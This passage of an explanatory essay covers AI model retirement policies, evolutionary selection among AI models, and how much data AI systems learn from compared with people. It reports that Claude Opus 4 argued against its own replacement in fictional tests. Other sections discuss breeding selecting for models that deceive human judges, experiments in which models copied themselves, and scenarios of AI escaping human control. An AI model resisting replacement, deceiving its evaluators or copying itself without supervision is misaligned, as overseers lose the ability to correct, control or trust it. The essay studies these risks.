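*T* = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *P*<sup>0.8269</sup>,

where *P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77. For a model with a billion weights, *T* is 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That agrees quite well with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size gave worse results after fine-tuning if their main training had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens. For 7 billion weights the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues saw no consistent decline in such models after 2 trillion.

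For a model with 100 billion weights, the same formula gives about 81 trillion tokens, but this model would be more than 300 times larger than any the team tested. The measured effect was also small, and differences between the training languages often hid it when the team tested more than once a cycle. So there is good evidence that language models lose plasticity, but much less that this limits the largest ones.

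Nobody yet knows why the models' learning gets worse. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive. But in the model with 12 million weights, which was among the worst affected, the number of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse. Until the cause is clear, it is hard to say whether resetting units will work in large language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest it but did not test it.

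A developer can always undo a model's loss of plasticity by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything the model has learned since. Ordinary use doesn't reduce plasticity because it doesn't change the weights, so a model that has answered questions for two years is as able to learn as it was on its first day. Loss of plasticity would matter most to a developer who wanted one model to keep learning for years.

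### Hanson's ageing emulations

The economist Robin Hanson expected a similar problem in uploaded human minds, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of ems. Hanson argued that although their brains would not decay, ems would become less flexible as they gained experience and would eventually lose their jobs to younger ems.

As evidence, Hanson noted that older people tend to know more but adapt less easily to new methods, and he suspected that experience itself was partly responsible. He also noted that large computer programs become harder to change as programmers repeatedly adapt them to new demands, until writing a new program is easier. An em that had adapted closely to one kind of work might be equally hard to retrain.

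The human evidence is hard to interpret because people's brains age as they gain experience. Neural networks have no tissue to age, but they can still lose the ability to learn as they gain experience. This gives Hanson's argument some support, although small networks that learn to predict text are very different from an emulated brain.

Even if Hanson was right, an em's old age would differ from a person's. He expected employers to keep a copy of the em at its most adaptable, restart it whenever the work changed, and train it for the new conditions. The old em would still exist with all its experience and could retire to a slower speed that cost less to run.

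### Retirement is a decision

Companies withdraw working AI models largely to make room for new ones, much as early biologists suggested that animals age to make way for new generations. *Integrating evolutionary theory into a framework for the mechanistic evaluation* explains that most biologists now reject that idea for animals and treat ageing as a by-product of weak selection.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), brought it back for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some users had become attached to its agreeable manner. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model again on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers kept access for longer, but OpenAI will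 shut down the remaining versions on 14 January 2027.

In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. From then on, the pledge also covers models with significant internal use. The company will interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed these steps as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories.

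Anthropic gave several reasons, including the needs of researchers and of users who prefer an older model. It also cited safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no ethical way to do so. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests that retirement could harm.

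The pledge covers storage, which is cheap, but not access. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, keeping it available after retiring it in January 2026, 22 months after release. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it and other developers can apply for access. The company has not promised the same for later models. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, only a year after release.

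The three main developers differed considerably in late 2026:

| Developer | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards | Promise to keep weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | They fail | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | Usually 6 months, or 3 months for specialised models | They fail, though some customers may be able to arrange continued access | None in its retirement policy |
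| Google | No fixed period in its schedule | They fail or go to a newer model | None in its retirement schedule |

Customers may not notice that a model has been replaced, because Google redirects requests for some old models to newer ones. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would also go to newer models. A customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change.

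When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down every version that customers have fine-tuned from it. Customers who kept their training examples can use them to fine-tune a newer model, but not through OpenAI's self-serve system once it stops accepting new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

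## If AI systems need not die, what decides which ones are replaced?

Developers currently decide which AI systems to replace, and they retire old models largely to free chips for newer ones. Among people, death makes room for newcomers whether or not anyone wants it to. If progress depends on this turnover, a population that never has to die might keep its old methods and values for too long.

### Turnover without death

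A population adapts when some variants leave more descendants than others. Ronald Fisher, of the Fisher-Muller effect, worked out how fast this happens, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for separate generations. Let *f* be a variant's fitness, meaning the number of offspring it leaves. If the offspring are exact copies of their parents, then

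rise in mean fitness per generation = variance of *f* / mean of *f*.

Suppose half the population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so mean fitness should rise by 0.5. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result. Every two parents leave four offspring, three of them from the fitter variant, so the new mean is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

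The formula requires only that the weaker variant become a smaller share of the population, not that it die. Animals lose share by dying early or failing to breed, because food and space are limited. For AI models, the limited resource is chips. A developer that moves 90% of its chips from an old model to a new one changes the population almost as much as if it had deleted the old model, but it can still reverse the change.

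### When a leading scientist dies

Human fields may need deaths for another reason. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

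The team took the papers that each of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, a search algorithm found the articles closest to it in subject, and the team treated each group of articles as a subfield. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. Subfields also grow and fade for other reasons, so the team compared these 3,076 with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. The papers that defined the two sets of subfields came from the same journals and years, and had similar numbers of authors and citations.

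After a star died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes together imply a rise of about 5% in the total. The direct estimate for all papers was 5.2%, but it was imprecise. The deaths therefore had a much clearer effect on who wrote the papers than on how many were written.

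Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, and it was strongest among papers that later became highly cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research from outside it and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's papers. They seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views.

Few of the stars had formal power to keep these people out. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels, and another three edited journals. But the growth was larger where the star had been more eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They conclude that stars tend to hold their position "a bit too long".

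This result may not apply to mathematics, where research teams are much smaller, or to particle physics, where they are much larger. It applies even less directly to AI, because a model in storage does not intimidate researchers. The closest equivalent to a star scientist would be a model so widely used that researchers design their methods around it. It would have to lose that position before other approaches got a fair trial, but nobody would have to delete it.

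### Generations measured in weeks

Newer AI models already replace older ones quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The average interval between releases was 86 days. An average human generation of 26.9 years would contain about 114 such intervals.

The interval between AI releases only roughly corresponds to a human generation. Developers train several models at once, so a new release may have been developed alongside the last one rather than from it. Releases can also differ far more than human generations do, because developers can change the training text, methods and network design together.

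A developer can also keep the old version and bring it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. This could matter if AI systems come to design their own successors, as in Harris's model, where each program proposes new programs and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Improvement is not guaranteed in the model, because a program can be good at its job but bad at designing successors, and average fitness can even fall towards zero.

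The outcome changes if every program makes at least a small, fixed share of its offspring "locked" copies, which only ever copy themselves. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the best level any program in the family tree can reach, provided fitness has an upper limit. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, so its copies double each round, and 10% of its offspring are locked copies. The other 90% are new designs with a fitness of only 1. The locked copies grow from 10% of these descendants to 64% after four more rounds and 99% after ten.

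Locked copies have this effect only while they are running and competing for resources. Archived weights have no effect until somebody compares them with the new system and decides to go back to them. The model also leaves out merging and any communication between AI systems, both of which could let a weaker line recover without a locked copy.

### What breeders select for

In Harris's model, people control which programs multiply. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call this a "breeder" scenario. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread through open environments and people gradually lose control. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher.

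Müller and colleagues start from the conditions for Darwinian evolution, which don't include genes or cells. Things must multiply, pass on their traits and vary, and the variation must affect how many copies they leave. AI models can already meet these conditions with human help. Operators copy them, child models inherit their parents' weights, fine-tuning and merging create variants, and developers and users choose which variants to copy again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the researchers see two thresholds still ahead, because people maintain the systems and deployment rules limit open-ended evolution.

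Breeding moves capabilities towards whatever the breeders measure. If developers keep the models that score best on coding tests, later models will be better at coding. Farmers have bred animals this way for thousands of years without losing control of them. But according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI might be different. Unlike breeding a cow for more milk, breeding an AI system for cognitive ability may make it better at escaping, because the same ability helps it to deceive people.

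Breeders can also select for deception without intending to. Suppose human judges give one model 70 points for ability and 10 more because it misleads them about its mistakes. That model is copied instead of an honest one that earns 75. Harris proves that if ability and deception each add to fitness and are inherited independently, evolution with locked copies drives both to the highest level that successors can reach. Automatic tests would remove the reward for fooling human judges, although models could still exploit flaws in the tests.

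Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of missing the failure. With 100 million uses a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day.

### What an ecosystem selects for

In an ecosystem of AI systems, nobody sets the goal that decides which variants survive. A variant spreads if it gets more computing power, persuades more people to run it or is harder to remove. These traits may have little to do with intelligence. Rabies is a simple virus, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Imperfect attempts to control AI systems also select for variants that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

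In Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, short computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray's first program had 80 instructions and did nothing except reproduce. Copying errors created variants, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

Parasites soon evolved. One common type had only 45 instructions, because it had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so parasites multiplied fast wherever there were enough hosts. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Later, cooperating groups evolved, followed by cheats that exploited them.

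The parasites could do less than their ancestor, so a program can succeed in an ecosystem without being more capable. They also needed no intelligence or intention to cheat. But Ray gave his programs the ability to copy themselves from the start, and a program of 80 instructions fits almost anywhere. To copy itself, a leading AI model would have to move a very large file and find several scarce chips to run it. Tierra is therefore better evidence about what happens once uncontrolled copying starts than about how soon it might start.

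### Domesticated or feral?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could weaken human safety measures and leave selfish systems with the most influence. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that the evolution of AI is closer to domestication, because people with foresight choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient, unaggressive ones even in a ruthless market. They accept, however, that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

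In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds the same distinction in the work of Müller and colleagues, but thinks they overstate how close the danger is. In reply, they cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. These experiments show that part of the necessary ability exists, but not that a population is evolving in the wild. The UK's AI Security Institute had no evidence that models attempt to copy themselves spontaneously.

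For the leading commercial models, Boudry's description fits better today, because each model's developer decides which versions to train further and which to withdraw. Open-weight models are less clear, since thousands of people download, fine-tune and merge them, and nobody controls the whole population. But each copy still depends on somebody wanting it, so selection among them looks more like the work of many breeders with different tastes than like Tierra.

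Evolution might also begin outside the weights. In Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, the test is whether a whole agent system can become a lineage. They propose checking five properties:

- whether the system can start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or weights carry over to later versions
- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning
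- whether rewards, market success or survival favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to things such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

An agent that rewrites its own instructions and passes them to the next instance could meet several of these conditions while its weights stay the same. A developer who checked only the weights would miss the change. Rana and Singh therefore want developers to keep records of descent for prompts and memories as well as models, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

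### Could people and AI evolve as one unit?

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the biologist Paul Rainey asks when a person and an AI system together would count as a single evolutionary individual. Cells became parts of animals when the animal began to reproduce as a whole. By the same standard, the pair would have to produce offspring pairs that resemble it, so close dependence on a chatbot would not be enough.

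Rainey describes today's large language models as "persistence without descent", meaning that they accumulate changes through retraining but do not reproduce independently. This description fits a commercial service whose developer keeps updating it. Open-weight models fit less well because they have many child models, although people have to make them.

In one of Rainey's examples, every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families would then pass on both genes and AI, and natural selection could act on the combination. Selection might act on companies and their AI systems sooner. If a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, it could copy that system into a new branch and hire new people to work with it. Competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful branches, and perhaps the employees who followed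 the system's decisions most readily.

The human part might not end up in charge. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and no existing arrangement between people and AI reproduces in this way. But the analysis describes a kind of evolution that strict control over copying models might not prevent.

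### Copying skills or writing them down

Death also forces people to teach or write down what they know, whereas an AI system can copy what it knows to its successor. In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) argues that a population that copies its skills may never build up a shared culture, and tests this in a simulation.

Simple learning programs tried to match a hidden string of zeros and ones, improving their answers a little at a time. Random guessing gets half the digits right, for a score of 0.50. When a program died, its skill was either copied to its successor or lost. In the version where skill was lost, programs also wrote part of what they had learned into a shared record of limited size. Liu then gave only that record to a group of untrained programs.

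| When a program died | Score of individuals | Score of newcomers given only the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Its successor received a copy of its skill | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Its skill was lost, except what it had recorded | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Most of this very large difference comes from how Liu designed the experiment. Programs in the copying population wrote nothing down, so newcomers had an empty record and could only guess. The experiment shows that a written record can preserve a skill after the programs that learned it die, but not that immortality prevents programs from keeping one.

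Liu ran another version to test whether record-keeping would evolve when it carried a penalty, and it barely did. On average, programs were no more inclined to keep records when death destroyed skills than when successors received copies. A modest advantage appeared at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. Newcomers could usually relearn the skill within their own lifetimes, so the benefit of a record rarely outweighed the penalty. Liu concludes that when death destroys skills, a shared record is necessary for them to last, but the loss alone doesn't cause one to evolve.

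AI developers don't closely resemble either population. They copy weights and also keep training text, code and research notes. If a new network design couldn't use the old weights, Liu's copying population would be unable to transfer its skill to that design. A developer who still has the old model can have it write out lessons for the new one, which a dead expert can't do. The lessons may still omit rare knowledge, as distillation often does.

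### Entrenchment or a reserve of options?

Widespread use is more likely to entrench a model's methods than keeping its weights is, because customers build programs around the model's behavior and may resist a change. GPT-4o's users protested its withdrawal, but only delayed it. An archived model uses no chips and answers no questions, so keeping its weights does not by itself entrench its methods.

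Inheritance can preserve old traits for longer, since even a successor trained from scratch may learn from older models' text. In Liu's simulation, the correlation between a parent's success and its child's was about 1.0 under copying. It was about 0.39 among European nobles and about 0.05 between mathematicians and their doctoral students. The simulated figure follows almost directly from the copying rule, and success is only a rough measure of methods or values. Still, a copied model starts with its parent's opinions, whereas a human child has to learn them and may reject them.

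Old versions can also help a developer correct faults in a new model. If the new model has lost a skill or picked up a harmful habit, the developer can run it beside its ancestor to find the difference, then return to an earlier checkpoint or merge the two models to recover what was lost. Human societies can read what earlier generations wrote but can't ask them new questions, as a developer can with an old model.

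Preserving old models seems more likely to keep options open than to hold AI back, as long as people can compare versions and are willing to switch. The speed of replacement since 2025 supports that view. The risk of entrenchment is greater where models help to choose their own successors. Developers already use existing models to grade the answers of new ones during training. If a model's grading is systematically biased, it can reward the same bias in its successor, which may then pass it on when grading the next model, even if the original has been withdrawn from public use.

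## How much information can an AI system draw on, compared with a person?

A leading language model learns from more text than a person could read in hundreds of thousands of years. One system can therefore hold knowledge from thousands of specialities, more than any human expert could master. But a model learns much less from each sentence than a child does, and a lot of human knowledge isn't written down.

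### Counting the words

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by the early teens, and needs fewer than that to learn a language, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). BabyLM is a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters.

Nvidia's 2026 model Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 25 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 18.75 trillion words, or 187,500 times the child's 100 million. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their totals.

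Even the most avid adult readers barely narrow the gap. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who reads two books a week from age 8 to 78 finishes 7,280 books. Its most extreme example is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000. The table below assumes that a book has 80,000 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day.

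| Source of the words | Words | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| A child by the early teens | 100 million | 2.3 years |
| Two books a week for 70 years | 580 million | 13 years |
| Gladstone's claimed reading | 1.8 billion | 40 years |
| Nemotron 3 Super's training | 18.75 trillion | 430,000 years |

Reading the model's total would take about 430,000 years, longer than the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The total includes repeated and synthetic text, but if only a tenth of it were distinct human writing, reading that tenth would still take 43,000 years.

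### Does a child see more than a model reads?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, for a total of 20 megabytes a second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and has received roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes. A large language model of the time learned from about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each, so the child had received about 50 times as much data. For a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 23.

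The usual reply is that raw bytes are not usable information. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 1.2 gigabytes, but the child learns almost nothing from it. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of the bytes LeCun counts can't be necessary for either.

In 2025, the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed human performance in tasks from typing to memory and arrived at a much lower figure. They found that people handle only about 10 bits a second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries around one bit because English is so predictable. Striking a key harder doesn't raise the rate, because the text stays the same.

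Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second measures how fast people choose and act. Over 16,000 waking hours it comes to 72 megabytes, about a sixteen-millionth of LeCun's total, but a child may learn a lot from a scene without acting on it. What a child learns by seeing probably lies somewhere between 72 megabytes and 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, a range too wide to settle the comparison. Few writers describe how a cup tips over or how cloth folds, so LeCun seems to be right that a model that only reads misses much of this. The limit doesn't apply to AI systems in general, because developers can also train models on video.

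### Learning more from less

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that language models are usually trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child needs, yet do worse than people on many tests. The BabyLM contest's two main tracks limit training data to fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). The organisers want cheaper training methods and models similar enough to children to help explain how children learn.

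In the first round, in 2023, the winning models scored higher on the contest's tests, which are largely about grammar, than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. The organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally scored higher. A model can go through the same 100 million words hundreds of times, which no child does, so the organisers limited entrants to ten passes in the 2025 round.

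These results suggest that much of the gap in learning grammar comes from inefficient methods, and that developers can use more computation to make up for having less text. They don't suggest that 100 million words could replace 25 trillion. A small collection of text may contain every common sentence pattern but nothing about maritime law or liver enzymes, which a child doesn't know about either.

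The comparison also slightly overstates how efficiently the child learns, because evolution shaped the child's brain before any learning began. But the human genome can hold at most about 800 megabytes of information, and most of it has nothing to do with language. A trained model also has a head start when it learns something new. It can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context, which is closer to how an adult learns.

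### How much fits in the weights?

A language model can store only a limited amount of what it reads in training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this storage by training models on random data. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. GPT-type models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. When the team trained models on increasingly large datasets, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise and memorised less of the individual examples.

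Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight when models had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight in a small add-on to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and reports this as a minimum because longer training might have stored more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews earlier work and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

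At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can store 450 gigabytes. Its 25 trillion training tokens contain about 100 trillion characters. At one bit per character, that is 12,500 gigabytes, so the model can keep at most 3.6% of the information. It has to discard most of the wording and keep whatever helps predict many texts.

This is still far more than a person seems to retain. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of memory for words and pictures to estimate that an adult has retained about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The model's capacity is 3,600 times that, although his tests didn't cover skills such as walking or playing the violin.

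Facts also need repetition before a model stores them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Even a very large model may therefore fail to store a fact that appears only once in its training text.

### Two literatures that had not met

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 how reading widely can lead to a discovery. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers close in the cold. Medical papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. A separate group of papers, on diet, reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets clump less. Hardly anyone had cited papers from both groups. Swanson combined their findings and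 proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The reasoning has only two steps (fish oil changes the blood, and the state of the blood affects the syndrome), but somebody has to know both. If science consisted of 10,000 specialised literatures, they would form about 50 million pairs. A researcher who knows 20 of them well can check 190 pairs, while a model that has read all 10,000 could in principle check all of them. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of literatures known, so breadth is worth more than the extra facts alone.

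Most of the 50 million pairs have nothing useful in common, and many two-step chains that look sensible turn out to be false, so the hard part is picking the few worth testing. Swanson's idea still needed a trial, which another group published in 1989. Among its 32 patients, fish oil helped those with the ordinary form of Raynaud's syndrome but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

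Sometimes a problem has already been solved in the literature and nobody has noticed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that proofs of some had existed for years. Scientists can use a model's broad knowledge to search for existing answers like these. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and that their uses include reading and combining technical literature.

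### Old tools in new places

Mathematics is a good place to look for the effects of broad knowledge, because a proof needs no new measurements. Two results from May 2026 seem very similar to Swanson's.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a large number of points are placed on a flat surface. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a suitable grid, and an OpenAI model proved this wrong. The blogger vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, notes that every technique in the proof already existed and only their combination was new. An Ars Technica article reprinted by SoylentNews (2026) makes the same assessment. It describes AI models as having broader knowledge of past work than anyone alive and as readier to work through approaches that will probably fail.

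The other came from Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems about sums of whole numbers. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the model took 17 minutes to find the best possible kind of bound for one of them. It replaced part of an existing proof with a construction that specialists in combinatorics know well but that was not an obvious choice here.

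On a harder version of the problem, the model improved a bound by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, from exponential to polynomial. Rajagopal said the model's methods resembled his own but that, as far as he could tell, the key idea was "completely original".

### How OpenAI's model solved 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. It also reports that 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

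In August, Gowers took the small number of AI results as a sign that models were not yet better than people at everything, because their speed would otherwise have produced a large number of results (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). A large number did appear eight weeks later, and only 21% of them were counterexamples.

Some of the proofs consist largely of known parts. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

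Other proofs use material that the model could not have read. Its proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately, relies on an unfamiliar code. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, read the proof on the night of the release. She called the code "completely new" and "alien craziness" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She had expected a proof to use a different, more natural code.

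Two months earlier, *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argued that recombining known ideas, even with unlimited computing power, only searches existing kinds of object more thoroughly. By its own terms, the argument would fail if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful. The Unique Games code comes close to meeting that condition. A defender could answer that it is a new code, not a new category, and mathematicians will need time to find out whether it is useful elsewhere.

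In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has begun to sort the manuscripts by this criterion, starting with 38 of the 372 groups of papers. Xie tried to separate new lemmas and constructions from established tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie catalogues the candidates but leaves open whether each one is new.

### How much came from reading?

The amount of text that models learn from can't explain why they improved so quickly. Meta's Llama 3 had learned from about 15 trillion tokens by 2024, more than half as many as Nemotron 3 Super, and it was far from able to do research mathematics. According to Scientific American, AI systems had failed until 2025 at the kind of long proofs that the International Mathematical Olympiad requires. On 28 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model behind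 the October results. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 open problems. The amount of text grew much more slowly than the ability to use it, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably from training in reasoning and from longer thinking.

Brute search doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens. Epoch AI equates a working day of human thought with 240,000 tokens, so this is between four days and four months of work for a person. Experts had spent far longer on many of these problems. The zeta function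 result was an exception and apparently took much more computation.

Reading probably gave the model an enormous stock of tools, and reasoning let it pick the right ones and build what was missing. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company published the model's reasoning for only ten problems and no data on which ones it failed to solve. A list of failures would help a great deal. If the model mostly failed where no neighbouring field had a useful tool, that would suggest that its successes came mainly from the breadth of its reading.

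Training on a large amount of text also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will use a wide range of approaches. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof relied on. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human ones, and this held across separate runs and different models.

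### When the text runs short

Developers can't increase their training text indefinitely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The stock is twelve times what Nemotron 3 Super was trained on, so training sets that doubled every year would reach it in about three and a half years. The totals developers disclose have grown more slowly than that since 2024, so reaching it would take longer.

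Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), training on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training on new text, but further repetition soon added little. Developers can also add synthetic text written by an older model, at some risk of model collapse. But synthetic text can't contain a fact that was in neither the older model nor its sources.

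Much knowledge has never been public. Companies keep their designs and failed experiments private, and scientists discuss half-finished ideas in emails. Such material can be valuable enough to cause disputes. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. A company can give an agent access to its own files, but that only helps the instances working for that company.

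People also know things they have never put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any measurement changes, and might struggle to explain how they could tell. A model could learn some of this from recordings, if they exist.

Other facts are not known to anyone yet. *New Math from OpenAI*, which thezvi published within days of the October release, quotes the economist Kevin Bryan urging AI companies to do the same for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. Progress in those fields often depends on measurements that nobody has made. A model that has read every paper on a disease can suggest a better drug, but no paper records whether that drug is safe in people, and the model can't reliably work it out by reasoning alone.

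### Looking things up and trying things out

Live search keeps a model up to date and lets an agent look up rare facts that occurred only once in its training text. But a 262,000-token context holds only about a hundred-millionth as much text as Nemotron 3 Super was trained on, so the agent has to know what to look for. A search for papers on fish oil, for example, will only help with Raynaud's if the searcher already suspects that blood thickness matters. A model's broad, slightly imprecise knowledge is most useful for deciding where to look.

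Tools can also produce information that no text contains. An agent that runs a program learns what the program does, and one that submits a proof to Lean learns whether each step is valid.

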